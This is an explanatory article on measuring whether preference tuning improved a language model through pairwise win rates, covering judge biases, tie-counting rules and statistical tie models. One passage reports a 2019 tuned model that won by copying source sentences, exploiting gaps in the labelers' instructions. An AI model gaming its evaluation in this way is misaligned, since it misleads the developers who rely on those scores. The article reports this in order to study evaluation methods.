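# Win-rate comparisons between a preference-tuned language model and its earlier version

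## What is compared when a tuned model is judged against its earlier version?

A win-rate comparison tests whether further training improved a language model. An evaluator gives the same prompts to two versions of the model, shows each pair of answers to a judge, who may be a person or a language model, and counts how often the judge prefers the newer version's answer. Developers use this method because many chatbot requests, such as those for advice, summaries or stories, have no answer key.

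The comparison tests the effect of preference tuning, which trains a model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Preference tuning is one of the later stages meant to fix this.

### SFT, RLHF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out a weakness of SFT: its objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact,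 from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in comparisons. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine at a time for InstructGPT). The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a labeler would choose:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

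This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which equal rewards give a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train directly on the preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint (a saved state of the model). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and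 more stable to train than RLHF. DPO is now routine, and *Jais 2* (2026), which documents a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes using it on more than 200,000 preference pairs and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the other models that used it.

RLHF and DPO both use the model that tuning started from as a reference during training. This makes it an obvious baseline for the evaluation, though other baselines are possible.

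### Three kinds of earlier version

"Earlier version" can mean the checkpoint just before tuning, a model from the same pipeline trained without the new preference data, or the previous release, and a win rate against each measures something different.

Comparison with the checkpoint just before tuning measures the effect of the tuning stage as a whole. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compares a tuned version of LLaDA-8B-Instruct with the original. The tuning method learns from single answers marked good or bad, and is closely related to learning from pairs. The tuned model's win rate was 65.9% on one test set and 62.3% on another, with ties split equally. Both versions share everything up to the checkpoint, so the tuning must account for any real difference. But the tuning includes the preference judgments, the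 algorithm and additional training on more text. To test the effect of additional training, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT model on the preferred answers alone, with no comparisons. This did not significantly improve summarization, which suggests that the gains from preference tuning came from the comparisons.

Whether a particular batch of preference data was worth adding is a separate matter, and a win over the starting checkpoint can mislead about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B several times from one SFT checkpoint, using different parts of the same dataset. On held-out prompts from that dataset:

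| Preference data used | Win rate against the SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6% |
| Pairs that the selection rule kept | 84.0% |
| Pairs that the selection rule dropped | 64.3% |

Training on all the pairs did worse than training on the kept pairs alone. A developer who saw only the bottom row would think the dropped pairs were useful, because the model in that row comfortably beat its starting point.

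Running the same pipeline with and without the new data, then comparing the resulting models, shows the effect of that data. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for an Arabic–English dataset grounded in Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They trained a baseline, a model with their SFT examples added, and a model with both those examples and their preference pairs. Comparing the last two models isolates the effect of the preference pairs.

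A new training component can be tested the same way. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for the quality of a model's reasoning to an existing reinforcement-learning recipe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained with the existing recipe beat the original model by 11.8 percentage points (wins minus losses, averaged over three prompt sets). The model trained with the added reward beat the one trained without it by 7.7 points, and only this second figure measures the new reward's effect.

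With-and-without comparisons can mislead because two training runs can differ by chance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, left the error bars off one chart because they could not estimate the variation between runs, which they considered the largest source of noise.

Comparing a new model with the previous release shows whether users will be better off with it, but not why, because a developer may change the pretraining text, SFT examples, preference data and model size all at once. Jindal and colleagues also compared a later public release, LLaDA-1.5, with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and it had win rates of 57.2% and 60.3% on the two test sets. Their own model did better on both, but they caution that the results are not directly comparable because LLaDA-1.5 was trained on about 350,000 preference pairs from a different distribution.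 Their model also had an advantage because its training data and the test prompts came from the same two datasets.

The choice of opponent can change the win rate substantially. InstructGPT's answers won about 73% of the time against the SFT baseline and 85% against GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that put it in an instruction-following mode, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell to 71%.

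### Comparison with a fixed outside reference

Many published win rates come from comparing every candidate with the same opponent, either a human-written answer or another company's model, rather than with its own earlier version. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare each candidate's answers with those of a baseline such as a GPT model and rank candidates by win rate (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026, *JudgeArena*).

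Researchers can compare dozens of models by their win rates against a shared opponent, but a tuned model's win rate alone doesn't show whether tuning helped, because the earlier version may have scored just as well. Measuring improvement this way requires the difference between the two versions' win rates. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, found that labelers preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. That is good evidence that the small model was better, but it doesn't show how often a judge would prefer its summaries to the larger model's in a direct comparison. An opponent that is poorly matched in strength can also make a difference hard to detect. If both versions beat it on nearly every prompt, for example, their win rates can't differ by much.

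### The protocol, step by step

The evaluator first draws prompts that resemble the model's intended use and were not in either version's training data, since reusing training prompts would reward memorization. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer contributed both training and test prompts. Customers had written these prompts for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also tested on prompts written for GPT-3 and got much the same result.

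A comparison can also be unfair if its prompts were chosen because a model failed on them. Sencar and colleagues built their training set from prompts on which at least one of three models had given an unacceptable answer, and one of the three was the model they planned to tune. This selection is sensible for training, but in a test it would have biased the results against the baseline. They wrote 150 separate prompts for the evaluation.

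Next, both versions answer every prompt with the same instructions, length limit and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from a single RLHF model sampled at temperature 1 and at temperature 0, and the temperature-1 summaries won only 17% of the time. An evaluator who let the settings differ could therefore report a large improvement between two copies of the same model.

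The evaluator then removes anything that reveals which version wrote which answer. A judge who knows which answer came from the new model may favour it because they expect it to be better, or out of loyalty if they helped build the model.

The order in which the judge sees the two answers also affects the result. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, chose the first text 58.1% of the time. If the tuned model's answer always came first, a bias of that size would give it a majority of wins over an equally good opponent. The usual remedies are to randomize the order for each prompt, which cancels the bias on average, or to show the judge both orders, which doubles the number of judgments but exposes verdicts that depend on position. Phi-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 77.3% of matches, and the evaluators counted the rest as ties.

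Counting a judge's disagreements between the two answer orders as ties can lower its accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule improved agreement with people for judges that often reversed themselves, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points on a set of adversarial pairs with clear-cut answers, because it threw away correct verdicts. The swap can also fail. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports that an internal audit found 65 supposedly reversed comparisons in which the answers had not been exchanged, and all of them were rerun. Depending on how the scoring script reads the labels, such a bug either makes the judge look more consistent than it is or turns clear wins into ties.

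The judge also needs instructions on what "better" means. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO and RLHF summaries using two versions of the question. When asked only which summary covered the important information better, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time. When the question also mentioned conciseness, it chose DPO 54% of the time, so the added criterion changed the winner. Human raters chose DPO 58% of the time.

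Finally, the judge's verdict on each pair is recorded as a win for the tuned model, a loss or a tie. Some evaluations add a fourth outcome for pairs in which neither answer is acceptable. If the evaluator forces a choice, a judge with no preference produces arbitrary wins and losses. Without the fourth outcome, a win may mean only that the tuned model's answer was the less bad of two bad answers. Some software instead records how strongly the judge prefers one answer. The default judge in JudgeArena scores both answers from 0 to 10, and the program converts the difference into a probability, so a three-point lead counts as about 0.71 of a win.

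### History: 2019 to 2024

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on human preferences and compared it with the untuned model, supervised models and human-written summaries. Three labelers from the contractor Scale AI judged each of 1,024 test cases, and the majority decided the winner. The tuned model beat the human summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time, largely by copying whole sentences from the posts. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. A program that simply copied the first three sentences beat the tuned model 55% to 45%. The same pool of labelers had supplied the training judgments, which the team called "perilous", since a model can learn the labelers' habits instead of quality.

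Stiennon and colleagues kept hired labelers as judges but trained them until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The labelers compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit poster had written. Because the models had learned to write longer summaries, the researchers also adjusted for length, which lowered the win rate by about 5 points. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and compared each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. To address the concern that the same people had labeled the training data and judged the results, they hired a second group that had produced no training data, and its preferences were similar.

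Rafailov and colleagues (2023) made a language model, GPT-4, the main judge and used a smaller human study as a check. They compared the tuned model's outputs with outside references: human-written summaries and, for dialogue, the preferred answers already in the dataset. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) compared the tuned model with the SFT checkpoint on 1,000 test queries, randomly swapping the order of the two responses. Their judges were GPT-4 and a smaller model they had trained separately on human preferences.

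### How developers run the comparison now

Most evaluations in 2025 and 2026 use language-model judges, and the better ones take several of the precautions above. Jindal and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini judge every pair in both orders, then repeated this with gpt-4.1-mini, which lowered their headline figure from 65.9% to 63.8%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and reported wins, ties and losses separately, so readers can recompute the result under another rule for ties. Zhang and colleagues corrected their win rates for answer length and, alongside each win rate, reported scores for each model's answers on their own. Human judges are still used where the subject calls for them. Sencar and colleagues relied on domain experts, who did not know which model had written which answer.

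Evaluators now have to keep track of the judge's software too. Lushtaku and colleagues complain that vendors update closed models without notice and eventually withdraw them, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, after which nobody can repeat the evaluation. Their tool runs on open models and saves the judge's instructions, the order setting, the software versions and every verdict.

However, saved settings do not guarantee a stable result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) took 15 pairs of models whose order seemed settled and ran each judge ten times. Only 8 of the 15 orderings held under every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because different judges gave different orderings, and two because a judge's ordering changed between runs. In the last two, every judge ranked the expected loser higher.

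## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

A judge's verdicts on N comparisons consist of W wins for the tuned model, L losses and T ties. Developers turn these counts into a single number in at least four ways, and many papers call the result a "win rate" whichever method they use.

### Four summary numbers

| Name | Formula | With 45 wins, 25 losses, 30 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Win share | W / N | 45% |
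| Tie-adjusted win rate | (W + T/2) / N | 60% |
| Decisive win rate | W / (W + L) | 64% |
| Net win rate | (W − L) / N | +20 points |

(These formulas assume that the judge had no separate label for joint failure, where neither answer is acceptable.)

The break-even point for the win share depends on the number of ties. It is 50% with no ties and 35% with 30 ties in 100 comparisons. A reader who sees only the 45% and compares it with 50% would conclude that tuning made the model worse, although the tuned model won nearly twice as often as it lost. The tie-adjusted and decisive rates always break even at 50%, and the net win rate at zero.

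The tie-adjusted rate and the net win rate carry the same information. Since T = N − W − L,

(W + T/2) / N = (N + W − L) / 2N = 1/2 + (W − L) / 2N

so the tie-adjusted rate is one half plus half the net win rate. In the example, that is 50% plus half of 20 points. This makes it possible to compare papers that chose different numbers. The 11.8-point lead that Liu and colleagues reported is a tie-adjusted rate of 55.9%, and the 65.9% that Jindal and colleagues reported is a lead of 31.8 points.

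Converting to the decisive win rate also requires the number of ties. The decisive win rate's distance from 50% equals the tie-adjusted rate's distance from 50% divided by the share of comparisons that were decisive. In the example, 10 points divided by 0.7 gives 14.3 points, so the decisive win rate is about 64%. The decisive rate is therefore never closer to 50% than the tie-adjusted rate, and the gap between them grows with the share of ties. A result of 9 wins, 5 losses and 86 ties also has a decisive win rate of 64%, but its tie-adjusted rate is only 52% and its net win rate is +4 points.

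The decisive win rate shows which version is better when the judge sees a difference, while the tie-adjusted or net rate shows how much tuning changed the answers overall. No single percentage shows both, but publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### When the judge contradicts itself

Some ties come from the evaluator's rules rather than the judge's verdict. When an evaluator shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, the two verdicts sometimes favour different models. The evaluator can call this a tie, average the two verdicts (half a win and half a loss), or discard the pair.

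Suppose that all 30 ties in the example were reversals of this kind:

| Rule | Win share | Tie-adjusted | Decisive | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 45% | 60% | 64% | +20 |
| Average the verdicts | 60% | 60% | 60% | +20 |
| Discard the pair | 64% | 64% | 64% | +29 |

Counting a reversal as a tie and averaging its two verdicts both give the tuned model half a win, so the tie-adjusted and net win rates are the same under either method. Averaging lowers the decisive win rate because it adds 15 wins and 15 losses to the decisive comparisons. Discarding the reversed pairs keeps the decisive win rate at 64% but raises the net win rate from 20% to about 29%, because the same 20-win lead is divided by 70 comparisons instead of 100.

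Discarding prompts on which the judge reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of improvement. Reversals are more likely when two answers are close in quality, so the rule tends to remove the prompts on which tuning changed little. Counting reversals as ties treats them as evidence that the answers were equally good, when the judge may have a strong preference for one position.

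The tie rule and averaging can give different results if the judge can also declare ties. If the judge prefers the tuned model in one order and calls a tie in the other, averaging gives three quarters of a win and the tie rule gives half. If 20 of the 30 contradictions were of this kind, all in the tuned model's favour, averaging would raise the tie-adjusted rate from 60% to 65%. An evaluator should therefore state the rule and the number of contradictions, because a phrase such as "both orders judged, ties split equally" doesn't specify how these partial disagreements are counted.

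### Tie rates depend on the judging format

An evaluator can ask a judge which of two answers is better, or ask it to score each answer separately and then compare the scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. Most of the answers came from Llama models of similar quality. When GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal for 59.8% of pairs. When it saw both answers and could reply "A", "B" or "TIE", it called a tie on 3.9% of pairs.

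Ties occurred mainly because the judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different scores, so two answers of somewhat different quality often got the same one. It could usually tell them apart when asked to compare them directly. Landesberg examined 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally but that had different scores in a stored set of reference ratings. In direct comparison, GPT-5 made a choice on 97.9% of them and matched the reference 78.5% of the time.

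This does not show that 3.9% is the true rate of equality. GPT-5 matched the reference on 94.1% of pairs with a large difference in reference score, but on only 66.3% of pairs with a small one. A judge that almost never calls a tie therefore often disagrees with the reference on close pairs. The reference ratings are only a proxy for quality, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made those pairs easy to judge.

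A change of format can be mistaken for a change in the model because it can change the tie rate. If the decisive win rate stayed at 64%, the tie-adjusted rate would be 56% with a tie rate of 59.8% and 64% with a tie rate of 3.9%. Tie-adjusted rates from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even for the same pair of models.

### Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. It gives model 1 a λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) chance of winning, where each model's strength is λ = e^r and r is its reward. Two standard extensions add ties, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind each.

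Davidson's model adds a third term to the denominator:

P(1 wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂))

P(tie) = ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂))

The tie parameter ν sets how readily the judge calls a tie. At zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong models tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), so a value of 2 means that they tie half the time. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where the formula above has ν, so their values are half as large.)

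Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal λ₁/λ₂ however many ties there are, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. For a single pair of models, both parameters can be calculated directly from the counts. If the tuned model has 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, the strength ratio is 45/25 = 1.8 and ν is 30/√(45 × 25), or about 0.89. Two equally strong models with the same ν would tie 31% of the time, only one percentage point more often, which is a reason not to treat a high tie rate as a sign that two models are equally good.

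Rao and Kupper began with the judge's perception. In their model, the judge perceives a difference between the answers, with some noise, and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold η. With θ = e^η,

P(1 wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + θλ₂)

P(2 wins) = λ₂ / (λ₂ + θλ₁)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. At θ = 1 the threshold is zero and ties disappear. Two equally strong models tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1).

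In Davidson's model, the win rate among decisive comparisons depends only on the strengths of the two language models, while in the Rao–Kupper model it also depends on the judge's threshold for declaring a winner. A judge who picks a winner only when the difference is large gives more one-sided verdicts on the same two language models, because noise alone seldom produces a large difference in the weaker one's favour.

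The choice of statistical model therefore changes the estimated strengths. The same 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties give a strength ratio of 1.8 under Davidson's model and 1.57 under Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win before fitting Bradley–Terry gives 1.5. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, has used this half-win rule, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

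A single before-and-after comparison cannot show which tie model is right, because each has two free parameters and fits the counts of wins, losses and ties exactly. Data on many pairs of language models can show where the tie models fail. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both tie models to Arena votes with one tie parameter for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary by pair, with each language model contributing its own part, reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Some pairs tie far more often than others for reasons other than the language models' strengths.

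### Why versions of one model tie often

Two versions of one model usually share most of their training and tend to write alike. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects voting, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted pairs of models by relation: versions of one model (such as two dated releases of GPT-4), different sizes of one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), other models from the same lab, and unrelated models.

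Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% of votes between sizes of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When pairs were grouped by how close their scores were, the difference remained in three of the four groups that contained version pairs, so the tendency of versions to be close in strength doesn't seem to fully explain it.

When voters did choose between two versions, their votes were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted. To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

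log-odds that model 1 beats model 2 = k × (score₁ − score₂)

The multiplier k was set to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated for the others, with ties left out. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of a model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes of a model, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted decisive win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Individual pairs can differ from the prediction by more than this. Based on the scores, a preview release of Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating the later Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

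#### The correlated-noise explanation

A voter's impression of an answer depends on the model's general quality and on many other things, such as the topic and the voter's taste in formatting. Many of these influences are the same for two versions of a model. If both versions write long bulleted lists and the voter dislikes such lists, the dislike counts equally against both answers and doesn't affect the comparison. The vote then depends on the few details in which the answers differ.

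Suppose the noise in each impression has variance σ² and the noise in the two impressions has correlation ρ. The noise in the difference between them then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). As ρ rises, this variance shrinks and a given gap in quality decides more of the votes. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions. If unrelated models already have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible given how much training data they share, the correlation between versions is 0.63.

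The same mechanism could also produce the extra ties if voters have a threshold like the one Rao and Kupper described. For example, if the quality gap is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the noise in the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the tie rate is 38% and the decisive win rate is 61%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.73, a multiplier of 1.37, raises the tie rate to 49% and the decisive win rate to 67%. With less noise, more of the perceived differences fall below the threshold, and those above it favour the better model more often. Bakshi and colleagues leave this combined model for later work and estimate the tendency to tie separately from the one-sidedness of votes.

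The text of the answers partly supports the explanation. Version pairs were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations above the average pair in wording similarity, and pairs with more similar wording tied more often. In a newer set of about 136,000 votes from 2025, wording similarity predicted one-sidedness so well that knowing how the models were related added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes, however, knowing the relation still improved the prediction after the researchers accounted for wording and style. They also cannot rule out that the correlation comes instead from voters disagreeing about traits that both versions share.

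There is little evidence on versions specifically. The multiplier of 1.37 comes from 17 pairs in 12 model families. It held up when the researchers restricted the prompts to English or to code, and when they allowed for changes in the models' scores from week to week. In the 2025 votes, the version multiplier was 1.23, but its interval ran from 0.97 to 2.37, so those votes alone are compatible with no effect. In addition, many of the version pairs are successive public releases, which can differ in more than preference tuning.

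#### How the result depends on the tie rule

| Treatment of ties | Multiplier for versions | Multiplier for sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Davidson's model, every tie | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Each tie as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 |

The low figures in the last row come almost entirely from the tie rates. Counting ties as half wins moves every pair's win rate towards 50%, and moves it further for pairs of versions because they tie more often. Near even odds, this rule multiplies a pair's margin by its share of decisive votes, which is 56% for versions and 65% for unrelated models. Multiplying 1.37 by 56/65 gives 1.18, close to the 1.19 in the table. Votes between versions are still just as one-sided when voters pick a winner, but the extra ties hide most of the effect.

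Arena voters can mark both answers as bad. Such a vote records a joint failure, not a judgment that the models did equally well. Bakshi and colleagues do not state whether their tie rates of 44% and 35% include these votes. Their distinction between plain ties and every tie suggests that the "every tie" Davidson row includes them. If so, joint failures account for the drop from 1.43 to 1.21 between the two Davidson rows. Until that is settled, the 44% is best read as the share of votes with no winner.

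#### Consequences for testing a new version

Instead of comparing a new version directly with the old one, a developer could estimate how it would fare from each version's results against other models. The Arena study indicates that this makes the two look more alike than they are. To match votes held out from the fitting, the log-odds between related models had to be about 9% larger than ordinary scores implied. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

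Bakshi and colleagues then simulated a developer with a fixed number of decisive votes to spend, and measured the typical error in the estimated win rate between the two versions:

| Decisive votes | Against other models | Between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

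Votes against other models leave a bias of about 2.5 points, however many votes are collected. The simulation assumes that the fitted multipliers are correct, so it shows what follows from the Arena result but adds no evidence for it.

Language-model judges show a similar pattern. Bakshi and colleagues had four of them compare eight models' answers to 200 prompts. The models included two version pairs, and the judges could not declare a tie. The multipliers for versions ranged from 1.15 to 1.49, and the interval excluded 1 for three of the judges.

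The researchers also tested what happens when a judge chooses among three answers. If similar answers compete mainly with each other, adding a second version of a model should take more votes from the first version than from an unrelated rival. They found this effect when they pooled the prompts, but it was small. When they compared choices within each prompt, it was clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may therefore arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

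### Sharing random numbers between two versions

Some of the difference between two versions' answers is due to chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even two identical copies therefore usually give different answers to the same prompt, and a judge may prefer one of them.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove this source of difference by giving both models the same random numbers. A common way to draw a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. Two models that use the same random numbers will pick the same token if their probabilities are identical, and usually will if their probabilities differ slightly. In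 practice the evaluator runs both models with the same random seed, which takes no extra computation but requires that they share the same set of tokens.

They work out the effect exactly for a prompt that has two possible one-token answers, one of which the user prefers. Say the tuned model gives the preferred answer 70% of the time and the earlier version 60% of the time. With separate random numbers, the tuned model wins when it gives the preferred answer and the earlier version does not, which happens 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time. With shared random numbers, the tuned model gives the preferred answer whenever the earlier version does, plus another 10% of the time:

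| Random numbers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Decisive | Tie-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 28% | 18% | 54% | 61% | 55% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 55% |

The win share falls by almost two thirds and the decisive win rate rises to 100%, although neither model has changed. The net win rate is +10 points in both rows, equal to the difference between the models' chances of giving the preferred answer. In this setting, the net and tie-adjusted rates measure the models, while the win share and decisive win rate also depend on how the evaluator sampled the answers.

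Ranking models by win share can put the best one last. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case with three models and two prompts in which the models give the preferred answer 70%, 69% and 69.5% of the time on average. The 70% model has the lowest average win share of the three when the models use separate random numbers, and the highest when they share them. Its average net win rate is the highest in both cases.

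In one experiment, GPT-4o judged answers to 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and could declare ties. The models were three sizes of Llama and three compressed copies of the 8B model. When the models shared random numbers, ties between the 8-bit copy and the original 8B model rose by 24%, and win shares generally fell. With separate random numbers, the original and this copy were statistically indistinguishable at the top of the ranking, with average win shares of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared numbers, their average win shares were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first.

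The experiment did not compare a preference-tuned model with its earlier version. If tuning changes the token probabilities more than compression does, the effect should be weaker for that pair than for compressed copies. The effect disappears for very different models. But a developer who changes how the random numbers are set between two evaluations should expect the tie rate to change, even if the models stay the same.

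### Easy and objective prompts

The prompt also affects how often the judge calls a tie. If someone asks for the capital of France, both versions will probably answer correctly, giving the judge little reason to prefer either. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that draws in Arena votes reflect properties of the prompt, such as how easy it is, more than equal ability.

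Their first test concerned rating systems such as Elo, which adjust two models' ratings after every vote. After a draw, these systems move the two ratings closer together, treating the draw as evidence of equal ability. The researchers switched off this adjustment and used the ratings to predict each later vote, including the draws. This raised the four systems' accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms across three sets of Arena votes. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes. The absolute gain was small. On one set, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

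For the second test, GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, and the other prompt ratings showed no clear difference. The gap between the two models' own ratings had little effect, with draws 4% to 11% less likely only in the tenth of votes where the gap was widest.

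The weak link between draws and rating gaps is compatible with closeness making ties more likely, because Davidson's model assumes this effect and also predicts a weak link. With the tie parameter of 0.89 from the earlier example, equally strong language models tie 31% of the time. If one model is strong enough to win 75% of decisive votes, the two still tie 28% of the time, a relative drop of about 10%.

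A rating also measures a model's average performance over many prompts, whereas a draw concerns one pair of answers. Two models of very different ability can give equally good answers to an easy question, and a draw is then accurate. Tang and colleagues show that a draw is poor evidence about overall ability, but not that voters call draws when the answers differ in quality. Their difficulty and subjectivity ratings come from a single language model, and easy prompts are often objective, so the effects of difficulty and subjectivity may overlap. They also do not separate out votes that both answers are bad, and easy prompts are unlikely to explain those votes.

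Easy prompts also cannot explain the high tie rate between versions in the Arena study, since Bakshi and colleagues found that related and unrelated model pairs received similar prompts.

The result depends partly on the choice of prompts. Adding 100 easy prompts to the example at the start, all of them ending in ties, would give 45 wins, 25 losses and 130 ties. The decisive win rate would stay at 64%, while the tie-adjusted rate would fall from 60% to 55% and the net win rate from +20 to +10 points. If users send that many easy prompts, the lower figures describe the improvement they will notice. If the evaluator added the prompts only to make the test set larger, the lower figures understate the improvement users would see.

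## What does a win rate say about how much better the model became?

The counts from an evaluation estimate an underlying quantity, which is an average over prompts, over the answers that each version might write, and over the judge's verdicts:

win rate = E_x E_y E_y₀ [P(the judge prefers y to y₀, given x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the tuned model's answer and y₀ is the earlier version's answer. Each E is an average over the possible values, weighted by their probability. For each prompt, an evaluator who collects one answer from each version and one verdict samples each answer and the verdict once. The formula gives the tie-adjusted win rate, which counts a tie as half a preference, so two copies of the same model have a win rate of 50%.

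### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

A developer could compute many other scores from the same preferences, such as an average reward. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) proved in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate satisfies two conditions.

The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt and one fixed answer from each version. If the judge prefers the tuned model's answer with probability p, the score must be h(p), for some function h that always increases with p. Without this condition, a model could score well by giving answers that the judge dislikes.

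The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight every case by how often it occurs. If 30% of prompts are about code, the overall score must be 0.3 times the score on code plus 0.7 times the score on everything else. The score must follow the same rule for mixtures of the tuned model's answers and for mixtures of the opponent's answers.

Any evaluation is a mixture of single cases, each with one prompt and two answers. Preference-consistency sets the score of each case at h(p), and prevalence-consistency makes the overall score the average of the case scores. This gives the formula above with h(p) in place of p.

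The ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p, but the theorem allows other choices of h, which can rank models differently. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. Tuned model A wins 95% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, while tuned model B wins 70% on both. B has the higher win rate, 70% against 67.5%. If h is instead the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), A scores higher, 1.27 against 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so this score is the average gain in reward, which RLHF tries to maximize. Evaluators rarely have the data to use it, because it requires an estimate of p for each pair of answers and most judges give only one verdict per pair.

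The theorem takes the opponent, the prompts and the judge as given. Changing any of them produces a different win rate that meets both conditions equally well. The theorem also covers only scores that depend on preferences alone. If the judges never check citations, no score computed from their preferences can show whether the citations are real. The theorem is a good reason to choose a win rate over other summaries of the same verdicts, but not over a test of factual accuracy.

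### The best-of-n scale

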